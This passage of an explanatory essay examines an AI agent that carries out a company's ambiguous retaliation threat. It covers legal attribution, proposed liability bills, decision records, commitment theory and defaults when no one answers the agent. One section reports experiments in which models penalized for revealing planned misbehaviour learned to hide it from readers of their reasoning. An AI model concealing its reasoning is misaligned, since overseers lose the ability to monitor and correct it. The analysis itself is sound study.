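| 7 | Acts of such organs and bodies even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions | The agent misreads the threat |
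| 8 | Acts of people who are following the state's instructions, or are under its direction or control | Alpha hires an outside firm for one operation |
| 11 | Acts that the state acknowledges and adopts as its own | Alpha's government defends the cut-off and keeps it in place |

Under Article 7, a state cannot disown an agent's misreading by saying "we never meant that" if the agent is an organ of the state and acts in that capacity. The misreading is the state's act, just as a correct reading would be.

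Article 7 doesn't mention the people whom Article 8 covers, so a government that hires an outside firm could argue that cutting Beta off over a contractor went beyond its instructions. This argument is weaker if the government controls the agent, because control is an alternative to instructions under Article 8. *Treaty-Following AI* cites the Tallinn Manual, an expert guide to international law in cyberspace, which treats the ability to order an operation to stop as a sign of effective control. A government that can switch its agent off has that ability. *Treaty-Following AI* also argues that an agent could count as a state organ, even without formal status, if it depends completely on the state for its computing power and goals.

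Article 11 covers conduct that a state adopts as its own after the event. In 1979 militants seized the US embassy in Tehran, and the International Court of Justice held the following year that Iran's government had made the occupation its own by approving it and deciding to continue it. If Alpha's government learns of the misreading on day two and leaves Beta disconnected until day 30 as a matter of policy, it will struggle to present the other 28 days as the agent's mistake. Article 30 would in any case require Alpha to stop a continuing wrongful act.

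None of these articles depends on who chose the reading. *Treaty-Following AI* explains that the rules depend on attribution, not on fault or on what caused the act. Alpha would be responsible for cutting Beta off whether a minister, an engineer or the agent itself chose R1. Joint choice again makes a difference, because under Article 20 an act is not wrongful towards a state that validly consented to it, provided the act stays within the limits of that consent. If Beta agreed to R1, it consented to losing the link in the cases R1 covers.

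The same question about contractors applies to Beta's responsibility. Article 22 excuses an otherwise wrongful act if it is a lawful countermeasure, which must respond to the other state's wrongful act and meet further conditions such as proportionality. The contractor's outage counts as Beta's act only if Beta instructed, directed or controlled the contractor, or if another attribution rule applies. R1 includes none of these tests, so it would make Alpha's agent retaliate against Beta even if the contractor had acted alone. Alpha couldn't then justify the cut-off as a response to an attack by Beta, though Beta might have broken a separate duty to take reasonable care. A government's translator should therefore check each reading against both the law and what the government wants.

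Some lawyers raise a serious objection to applying the articles to AI at all. In its commentary, the Commission reasons that a state can't act by itself, so people must contribute "some action or omission" to anything that counts as its act. These lawyers conclude that an AI agent can't be a state agent under current law. *Treaty-Following AI* replies that "some" is a loose requirement, since people configure, instruct and deploy the agent. The reply is persuasive for a retaliation condition, where one person wrote the threat and another switched on the agent that carries it out. It would be weaker for an agent that invented its own threat. States can avoid the argument by stating in their treaty that each is responsible for what its AI agents do.

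### American proposals to make developers liable

For private companies, members of the US Congress have proposed letting injured outsiders claim directly against AI developers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act that would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If the Act covers the model behind Alpha's agent, Beta would be such a third party.

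The draft is far from becoming law. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced only an outline on 19 November, when the sponsors were still seeking comments on the text. By 4 December there was a discussion draft with one Republican backer, Celeste Maloy. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Democrats will have a new chance to pass AI rules when they retake Congress in 2027, possibly with some Republican help, but President Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry.

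For Alpha and Beta, liability would depend largely on whose intention makes an action "unintended". If it is the customer's, Alpha could write a vague threat, benefit from its deterrent effect, and leave the developer to compensate Beta by saying it had meant something narrower. If it is the developer's, a model that followed a reasonable reading of Alpha's sentence may have done what the developer intended. A sensible rule would make the developer liable when the model does something no reasonable reading allows, such as cutting off a company Alpha never named, and leave the choice between reasonable readings with the principal.

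Two other proposals divide liability between the developer and the deployer, the business that puts the system to use (here, Alpha). Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* describes the AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from September 2025. The bill would let people sue developers for defective design, failure to warn or broken warranties, or under strict liability. To prove a design defect, Beta would have to show that a reasonable alternative design was feasible, and an obvious candidate is an agent that asks its principal whenever two readings conflict.

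A deployer would be liable under the bill for substantially modifying the system without permission or intentionally misusing it. Writing an ambiguous sentence seems to be neither. If the developer is available and solvent, Alpha could then ask the court to drop Alpha from the case, unless Alpha is liable for another reason, such as breaking its contract with Beta. That would be an odd result, because the developer never saw the ambiguous sentence.

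Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026 would protect Beta better. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230* (2026), it provides for joint and several liability when developer and deployer both contributed to the harm. Suppose a court finds Alpha two thirds responsible and the developer one third. Beta could collect the whole $3 million from either, and whoever pays would have to recover the other's share. Alpha and the developer, rather than Beta, would have to work out who chose R1.

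These proposals suit defects in a model better than ambiguities in a customer's instructions. A developer has sold a faulty product if its model ignores the word "staff", but if the customer didn't explain whether "Beta" includes contractors and the model had to decide, the developer's only fault may be that the model didn't ask.

### The person nearest the button

Even if Alpha pays, it may blame the wrong employee. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. A car's crumple zone protects the driver in a crash, but in Elish's account the human operator takes the blame and so protects the technology and its makers. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected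 and the pilots lost control. Critics blamed the pilots, but flying with automation had given them little practice for such a failure.

Suppose a manager at Alpha approved R1 as a logical formula without understanding it. That wouldn't be unusual, since people in the capture-the-flag experiment judged such formulas correctly less than half the time. But Alpha chose to make the threat and could have insisted on a better approval procedure, so the company itself isn't a crumple zone.

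How far the manager should answer for a wrong reading depends on what the manager was shown. If the manager had ten minutes and saw only symbols, the signature is good evidence that Alpha authorized deployment but very poor evidence that anybody decided to count contractors as part of Beta. In that case, whoever designed the approval step deserves more of the blame. But if the manager read "A Beta contractor causes a 40-minute outage and we are 80% sure of it. Cut Beta off?" and answered yes, the manager chose R1 and can fairly answer for it.

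In an intermediate case, the translator attached a list of plain examples and the manager signed without opening it. Excusing that manager would give everyone at Alpha a reason not to read the examples. The manager should answer for carelessness, but not for deliberately choosing to punish contractors.

Alpha may also be tempted to make the opposite mistake and blame the AI agent instead of the nearest human. The agent loses nothing by being blamed, and everyone who wrote, translated or approved the sentence escapes blame. To avoid both mistakes, Alpha needs to know what each person saw before the event.

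### What the record should contain

The translator can make one entry for each ambiguity that could change an outcome, at the time somebody resolves it. For the question about contractors, the entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Original sentence | "If Beta seriously attacks our payment network, cut Beta off for 30 days." |
| Readings considered | "Beta" means staff only, or staff and contractors |
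| Distinguishing case | A contractor causes a 90-minute outage; confidence 95% |
| Answer | Retaliate |
| Who chose | Head of payments, who saw the case in plain English |
| Authority | Board resolution of 3 March, which lets the head of payments set the terms |
| When | 12 March; rule deployed on 20 March |

The record needs separate entries for length and confidence. People will be most tempted to skip the authority field, because everyone usually assumes that somebody had permission, but that field shows whether Alpha chose the reading or an engineer guessed it.

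This entry shows that in March Alpha meant to punish Beta for a contractor's attack, so Alpha can't plausibly deny it now. Alpha may still be right that 40 minutes was too short, but that belongs in another entry. If an engineer is listed under "who chose" and the authority field is blank, Alpha has a complaint against the engineer, and perhaps against the manager who let the rule go live that way. If the recorded answer is "hold back" but the agent retaliated, Alpha can run the case through the deployed rule. If the result is "retaliate", the rule doesn't match the decision, and nobody with authority chose what the agent did.

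A missing entry is harder to interpret, because nobody may have noticed the ambiguity, or somebody may have deleted the entry after the outage. Alpha can rule out such a deletion by sending an outside party a cryptographic fingerprint of the record on the day of deployment. The fingerprint is a short code that no longer matches the file if anyone alters it. Later answers should go into new entries, so that a change of policy in June doesn't overwrite what Alpha decided in March.

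The record should also include the list of variables and the version of the model and its instructions. The agent's evidence about the event should go in a separate log, because the attribution can be wrong even when the reading was good, for example if the contractor turns out to have been asleep at the time.

Alpha's lawyers may dislike this record, because an entry showing that Alpha knew contractors were a doubtful case and chose the broad reading anyway would help Beta in court. But the record also protects engineers and managers, whose colleagues could otherwise blame them for choices they didn't make. Since Alpha has mixed motives, its partners or insurers might do well to require the record by contract.

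### Why the agent's written reasoning can't replace it

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but that text can be an incomplete record of how a reading was chosen. The agent might note that a contractor caused the outage, recall that the contract makes Beta responsible for contractors, and conclude that it should retaliate. If the translator has already coded R1, though, the agent never considers the question, and its reasoning can't show who answered it. The text also can't establish that the agent had authority to choose.

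When the agent chooses the reading, its stated reasons may not be its real ones. *Treaty-Following AI* explains that some complex problems force a model to write out its real reasoning, because a false step would spoil the answer. Legal interpretation often lacks this check, since a false premise can make a conclusion easier to reach. Training can also make models hide their reasoning. The paper cites experiments in which researchers penalized models for openly planning misbehaviour in their written reasoning, and the models learned to conceal those plans. Some experimental models do part of their reasoning in strings of numbers, which leaves no readable record of that part.

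One reply is that nobody can read a human judge's mind either. People trust judges partly because they decide similar cases alike and ignore what they ought to ignore, and *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that states could test AI agents in the same way. Such tests are a good way to predict what an agent will do, but they don't help settle, after a false retaliation, whether Alpha had left that decision to the agent.

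Alpha should keep the written reasoning as evidence and test it. If the agent wrote that it relied on the contract's clause about contractors, Alpha can remove the clause and rerun the same event several times. If the agent still retaliates every time, the clause probably didn't decide the matter, though the agent may have had a second reason that was enough without it.

### Who may see the record

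Alpha's board needs the whole record, and the translator needs at least the entries on their own work. The developer may need an entry to find out why its model misread a sentence, but Alpha can first remove Beta's name and the details of its monitoring. A court or an arbiter may need everything, under a confidentiality order.

Beta has a fair claim to know why it lost its connection. Alpha can give it the entry on contractors and leave out the monitoring details. If Alpha chose to keep part of its reading secret, even that entry may reveal too much. If Alpha withholds it, Beta has only Alpha's word that the reading existed before the outage.

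An auditor sworn to secrecy can compare the record with its fingerprint, run the distinguishing cases through the rule, and check the rule against anything Alpha has published about it. External audits of AI are becoming more common. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. But those auditors examine developers, and can't be expected to review one customer's threat against a business partner.

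If Alpha picks and pays the auditor, Beta has little reason to believe the result, so the two companies should appoint the auditor together and share the fee. They also need to agree in advance what the auditor may tell Beta. If the auditor finds that Alpha lowered the threshold after the outage but can't tell anyone, the audit only lends credibility to the deception. Three yes-or-no answers would usually be enough: whether the record is older than the outage, whether the rule gives the recorded answers, and whether it matches what Alpha published. The file doesn't show whether the head of payments understood the question on 12 March, so the auditor would have to interview them to find out.

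## What should the agent do when no one can settle the reading in time?

Suppose the contractor's 40-minute outage happens at three in the morning, and Alpha has never settled whether contractors count. The agent sends a query and nobody answers. If it waits, Beta may learn that attacks at night go unpunished, but if it acts, it may cut Beta off for a month over something Alpha didn't mean to punish. Asking can weaken the threat even when somebody answers, because that person might call off the retaliation, and a threat is believable partly because nobody can.

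Alpha's agent often has more time than it seems. A 30-day cut-off that starts on Thursday punishes Beta about as much as one that starts on Monday. If the outage is still going on, the agent can block the traffic causing it without deciding whether Beta has "seriously attacked" anything, as long as it lifts the block when the trouble stops. The agent faces a real deadline only if waiting could leave it unable to respond, for example because Beta is about to close its account or because the attack will disable the agent. Much of the research on automatic retaliation is about nuclear weapons, where planners fear an attack of that last kind.

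### Schelling's argument for leaving no discretion

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) considers threats that the threatening side would rather not carry out. Alpha would lose business by cutting Beta off, and doing so can't undo an outage that has already happened. After an attack, both companies would therefore prefer to forget the threat. If Beta expects this, the threat won't deter it, so Alpha has to give up the option of forgetting. Schelling concludes that a party's power to constrain an opponent may depend on its power to bind itself.

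Vague wording lets the threatening side back down. If nobody has defined the limits objectively, both sides have a reason to find a reading under which nothing punishable happened, and the threatened side can help by arguing that a key word has several meanings. Schelling therefore advises leaving as little room for judgment as possible and tying the threat to visible acts, even somewhat arbitrary ones, such as carrying weapons rather than using them. He also points out the advantages of using an agent whose instructions nobody can change in time, and of being unreachable. On this view, Alpha's silence is useful because nobody can talk the agent out of retaliating.

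But Schelling's argument is against the freedom to excuse an act that the threat covers. Alpha can give up that freedom and still leave open what the threat covers. It could program the agent to accept only "contractors count" or "contractors don't count" as an answer, and to retaliate automatically if the answer is "contractors count". Nobody could reply "they count, but let it go this time". Schelling's argument also doesn't favour a particular reading, since thresholds of 30 and 60 minutes are equally firm.

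But an excuse can look just like an interpretation. A manager who doesn't want to lose Beta's business can rule that contractors don't count, and nobody can prove that the manager believes otherwise. Alpha can make such excuses less attractive by applying every ruling to later cases, so that a manager who lets Beta off today also exempts Beta's contractors in future. It can also let someone who doesn't manage the Beta account decide the question. If Alpha keeps a separate power to cancel any retaliation, however, it can stop a mistake but loses some credibility, because it keeps the loophole that Schelling warns about.

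### Do people believe automated threats more?

The best evidence on how much credibility automation adds comes from Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*. They gave people in Britain a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. In one version Putin keeps control of the launch, and in the other an AI system launches automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect such an attack.

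They ran the experiment on 800 members of the public in 2023, on about 1,060 more in 2024, and on 117 Members of Parliament (MPs) later that year. Each member of the public saw one of the two versions, and the MPs saw both in random order. An earlier version of the paper, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, gives more detail on the MPs' answers. The table shows how answers about the automated threat differed from answers about the human-controlled one.

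| | First public survey | MPs |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of a launch if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| Willingness to cross the line | Strong opposition rose from 10.9% to 20% | Support fell by about 9 points |
| Estimated chance of an accidental launch | Over 13 points higher | No significant difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

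The MPs became more willing to back down but no more convinced that Russia would launch. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less certain of their estimates, since nobody can reason with a computer, or may have thought that an automated threat would make backing down easier to justify to voters. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), they call the changes in attitude "meaningful but modest".

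The second public survey is the most useful for Alpha. The first told people that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence from the second because a real system might well include an override. The automated threat was still more credible than the human-controlled one, but its effect on willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant. This suggests that automation can add credibility without telling people that no human can intervene. It doesn't show what would happen if people knew that a human could intervene.

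Automation had fewer political drawbacks than Schwartz and Horowitz expected. *Out of the Loop* found that explicit nuclear threats, compared with a vague warning, made the public see Russia as more threatening, raised support for military spending and lowered support for nuclear disarmament. But automated threats did not have significantly larger effects than human-controlled ones. In the surveys, the main drawback of automation itself was the public's fear of accidents, and that fear might also make the target back down.

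None of these people had to interpret the red line, because "missiles or strike aircraft" is fairly clear. The experiments therefore test the effect of handing the launch decision to a machine, not the effect of having somebody rule on an ambiguous condition. Alpha's threat is also more believable than Putin's to begin with, because losing a business partner for a month is unpleasant but not suicidal. Automation therefore probably has less credibility to add.

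Beta would also need to know that the agent was automated. The survey respondents read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the Russian system was on. But as Schwartz and Horowitz point out, a real government would be unlikely to share its source code with an enemy and would have a reason to bluff.

### Committing to a signal instead of a response

An actor can also bind part of its behaviour and keep the final choice. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) models a defender who holds something that a challenger wants. The challenger doesn't know whether the defender is resolute and would fight for it, or irresolute and would give it up.

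A state can show resolve in two familiar ways. It can "burn money" by paying for something expensive, such as a military exercise, before any challenge. Or it can "burn bridges" by staking its reputation, so that it suffers only if it later backs down. Sawada and colleagues propose a variation on burning money. Before the defender knows how resolute it will be, it commits to a rule that sets how much it will spend at each level of resolve, but it remains free to fight or back down.

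The commitment lets a resolute defender spend much less on signals. Suppose the prize is worth 10 to an irresolute defender, and 40% of challengers would back down if they were certain of resistance. An irresolute defender that passes for a resolute one keeps the prize 40% of the time, which is worth 4. Without a commitment, a resolute defender must therefore spend 4 to show that it isn't bluffing. With a commitment, any visible expense is enough, because an irresolute defender can't depart from the rule. Suppose the smallest such expense is 1.

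A defender that will probably turn out to be resolute saves even more by reversing the signal, so that it spends money only if it is irresolute. If it has an 80% chance of being resolute, its average spending falls from 3.2 to 0.2.

In the model, this never leads to more war than burning bridges does. But a defender that can stake enough of its reputation still does better by burning bridges. Doing so sometimes leads to more war, because a defender that would otherwise have backed down may then have to fight.

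Sawada and colleagues suggest that laws or automated systems could enforce such a rule. For instance, Alpha's agent could reserve capacity with another payment company whenever Alpha's managers confirm they are willing to lose Beta for a month. Beta would see the reservation and take the threat more seriously, but Alpha could still decide whether to carry it out.

This doesn't solve the problem when no one at Alpha can be reached. The signal depends on how resolute the defender is, which the agent may not know without asking. The signal also shows only how much Alpha cares, so it doesn't settle whether "Beta" includes contractors. Honest signals also hurt an irresolute defender, since in the model every challenger then attacks it.

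### Four possible defaults

The agent needs a default reading to apply when nobody with authority has settled the matter in time. The default could be the narrowest plausible reading, the broadest or the most probable. The agent could also postpone the choice and respond in a small, reversible way, for example by delaying Beta's payments for a day and releasing them if Alpha rules that the event didn't count.

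| Default | What the agent does about the contractor's outage | Who gains from keeping Alpha silent |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowest (R2) | Nothing | Beta, if it wants to attack through contractors |
| Broadest (R1) | Cuts Beta off for 30 days | A competitor that wants Beta punished |
| Most probable | Depends on its estimate of what Alpha meant | Depends on the same estimate |
| Partial response | Delays payments for a day | Beta or a competitor, but less |

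Under the narrow default, the agent still retaliates for any event that both R1 and R2 cover. The default matters only for events on which the plausible readings disagree, so it matters less each time Alpha settles a reading in advance.

Choosing the most probable reading treats both kinds of error as equally bad. With the earlier losses of 100 for a false retaliation and 30 for a missed one, and a 60% chance that Alpha meant R1, an agent that follows this rule would retaliate. Its expected loss would be 40, compared with 18 for holding back.

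The partial response may be better still. Suppose the one-day delay causes a loss of 10 if Alpha didn't mean to punish the event and 15 if it did. If there is a 60% chance that Alpha meant R1, the expected loss is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 15 = 13. With these numbers, the delay is the best of the three actions whenever that chance is between 40% and about 86%. Below that range the agent should hold back, and above it the agent should retaliate.

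### Legal reasons for a narrow default

Lawyers have long had to decide what to do with doubt, and three of their rules seem to favour the narrowest reading.

Under the rule of lenity, American courts resolve serious ambiguities in criminal laws in favour of the defendant. In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), a man had been convicted under a stolen motor vehicle law for transporting a stolen aeroplane. The law covered any "self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails", which an aeroplane arguably is. The Supreme Court threw out the conviction, and Justice Holmes wrote that people deserve fair warning, in language they will understand, of what the law forbids. Beta could fairly argue that its contractors deserve the same warning.

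No further warning is needed if Alpha has already told Beta that it might count them. A deeper problem with the analogy is that lenity was meant for defendants who can't make a law ambiguous or stop the legislature from clarifying it, while Beta may be able to stop Alpha from answering its agent.

Courts may also read an unclear contract term against the party that wrote it (*contra proferentem*), because that party could have written more clearly and the other side often had no say in the wording. By the same reasoning, perhaps Alpha should bear the consequences of writing "seriously". But a threat is not a contract that Beta accepted, and if the two companies wrote the condition together, there is no single author to read it against.

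Reading an ambiguity against the author can also broaden a promise. Insurers often lose under this rule because courts give a broad reading to the cover they promised. If Alpha had promised a smaller partner that it would punish serious attacks on their shared network, the partner could use the rule to demand that Alpha punish more attacks.

The closest legal rule for threats is the one on states' unilateral declarations, which, like threats, one side makes without the other's agreement. In the *Nuclear Tests* cases of 1974, the International Court of Justice held that France had bound itself by publicly announcing an end to its atmospheric tests in the South Pacific. The Court added that statements limiting a state's freedom should be interpreted restrictively, and the International Law Commission repeated this in its 2006 guiding principles. A promise to retaliate limits Alpha's freedom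 to do nothing, so under this rule Alpha would keep that freedom when the promise's meaning is in doubt.

The analogy conflicts with Schelling's argument that a threat works by giving up some of the speaker's freedom, because the legal rule protects that freedom. The French declarations also created a duty to other states, whereas nobody can normally sue Alpha for failing to carry out a threat.

Fair warning is the best of these reasons. It justifies defaulting to the narrow reading when Beta acted in good faith, but it protects Beta much less if Beta knew its act was doubtful and chose a moment when Alpha couldn't answer.

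### How Beta can use Alpha's silence

Suppose again that Beta gains 20 from an attack and loses 50 from retaliation. The threat then deters Beta only if the chance of retaliation is at least 40%. Suppose also that the agent asks Alpha about every disputed event. Whenever Alpha answers in time, it rules that the event counts, and the agent retaliates. If Alpha doesn't answer in time, the agent closes the case without retaliating. If Alpha is silent 60% of the time, the chance of retaliation is exactly 40%. If Beta can keep Alpha silent more often than that, the threat no longer deters Beta.

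Beta doesn't need to make silence as likely if it doubts that Alpha would count the event. If Beta thinks there is an 80% chance that Alpha would count it, a chance of silence above 50% is enough. If Beta puts that chance at 50%, a chance of silence above 20% is enough.

To silence Alpha, Beta might jam its phones or flood its managers with other queries, but it may only need to attack on a holiday. Suppose Alpha is normally silent 10% of the time and Beta can raise this to 70%. Beta's expected loss from attacking then falls from 45 to 15, which turns a net loss of 25 into a net gain of 5. Beta still comes out ahead if it loses less than 5 in silencing Alpha.

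Schelling notes that people can sometimes avoid a threat by making themselves unavailable before anyone delivers it, but that being unavailable doesn't help once the other side has committed itself. But if Alpha's agent holds back until it gets an answer, Beta can benefit even after the commitment by making *Alpha* unavailable.

The agent can reduce that gain without always retaliating. The table assumes that Alpha counts every disputed event when it does answer.

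| What the agent does when Alpha is silent | Beta's expected loss if Alpha is silent 70% of the time | Silence at which deterrence fails |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back and closes the case | 15 | Above 60% |
| Takes a partial step that costs Beta 10 | 22 | Above 75% |
| Takes a partial step that costs Beta 20 | 29 | Never |
| Retaliates fully, with a 40% chance | 29 | Never |
| Always retaliates fully | 50 | Never |

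A partial step is enough to deter Beta, however long Alpha stays silent, if it takes away as much as Beta gains from the attack. A 40% chance of full retaliation deters equally well on average, but it is harder to correct. If the agent does retaliate, Beta loses a whole month over something Alpha may never have meant to punish.

A day's delay could still bankrupt a shop that takes payments through Beta, and Beta may treat the delay as an attack. If the two companies have a contract, a deposit would be better. Beta would leave money with a third party, the agent would freeze it after a disputed event, and Beta would get it back with interest if the ruling was in its favor.

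Schelling offers some support for small steps. He argues that a threat to punish each small violation a little can be more credible than one huge threat, because the threatening side loses less by carrying it out and can show early that it is serious. He also recommends penalties that start small and grow with time. He thinks a tactic of this kind persuaded de Gaulle's troops, who had said they would treat any effort to dislodge them as hostile, to leave a province of northern Italy in 1945. But if Alpha's agent keeps escalating while nobody answers, it ends up imposing the full penalty without a ruling, so the steps should stop at a limit that Alpha set in advance.

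### Late answers and deputies

The 60% limit arises because the agent closes the case when Alpha doesn't answer. The agent could instead keep the query open and retaliate if Alpha later rules that the event counted. Suppose the delay reduces Beta's loss from 50 to 45, and Beta thinks there is an 80% chance that Alpha will rule against it. Beta's expected loss is then 36, well above the 20 it would gain, so keeping Alpha silent for a weekend no longer helps.

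This only works if nobody at Alpha can let the query expire. By the time someone answers, the crisis is over and both companies may want to forget about it, as Schelling predicts. Alpha could send any query still open after 14 days to an outside arbiter, instructed to decide what the threat covered, not whether retaliation is still a good idea. Beta also has to know about the arrangement in advance.

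Delay doesn't help if the attack could destroy Alpha's ability to answer. The Soviet Union faced that problem, and its Dead Hand system was not fully automatic. Once switched on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and found no working communications link to the leadership, it gave launch authority to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker, as Schwartz and Horowitz explain. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan also delegated launch authority in some circumstances.

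A deputy can notice things that nobody anticipated when writing the rules. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and didn't pass the warning on. An agent with an unusual case has to decide what counts as an attack rather than whether one happened, but it needs similar judgment.

Alpha could name three deputies and let any of them settle a reading. If each is unreachable 20% of the time, for unrelated reasons, all three are unreachable only 0.8% of the time. But the reasons may well be related. If there is a 10% chance that an attack takes down their shared phone system, the figure rises to almost 11%. Giving one of the three a separate line would lower it much more than adding a fourth deputy on the same phones.

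The deputies' incentives also affect how they read the conditions. Schelling mentions handing a threat to someone whose pay depends on carrying it out and who suffers none of the resulting harm. This makes the threat credible, but the person would also gain by reading "Beta" as broadly as possible. Alpha would do better to pay its deputies the same whatever they decide, and to give them its earlier rulings to follow.

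Sometimes none of them will answer, and the agent will fall back on its default. Alpha should choose that default itself and test it before deployment, as it would any other reading. Otherwise an engineer will choose it, perhaps without noticing, by deciding what the program returns when a query times out.
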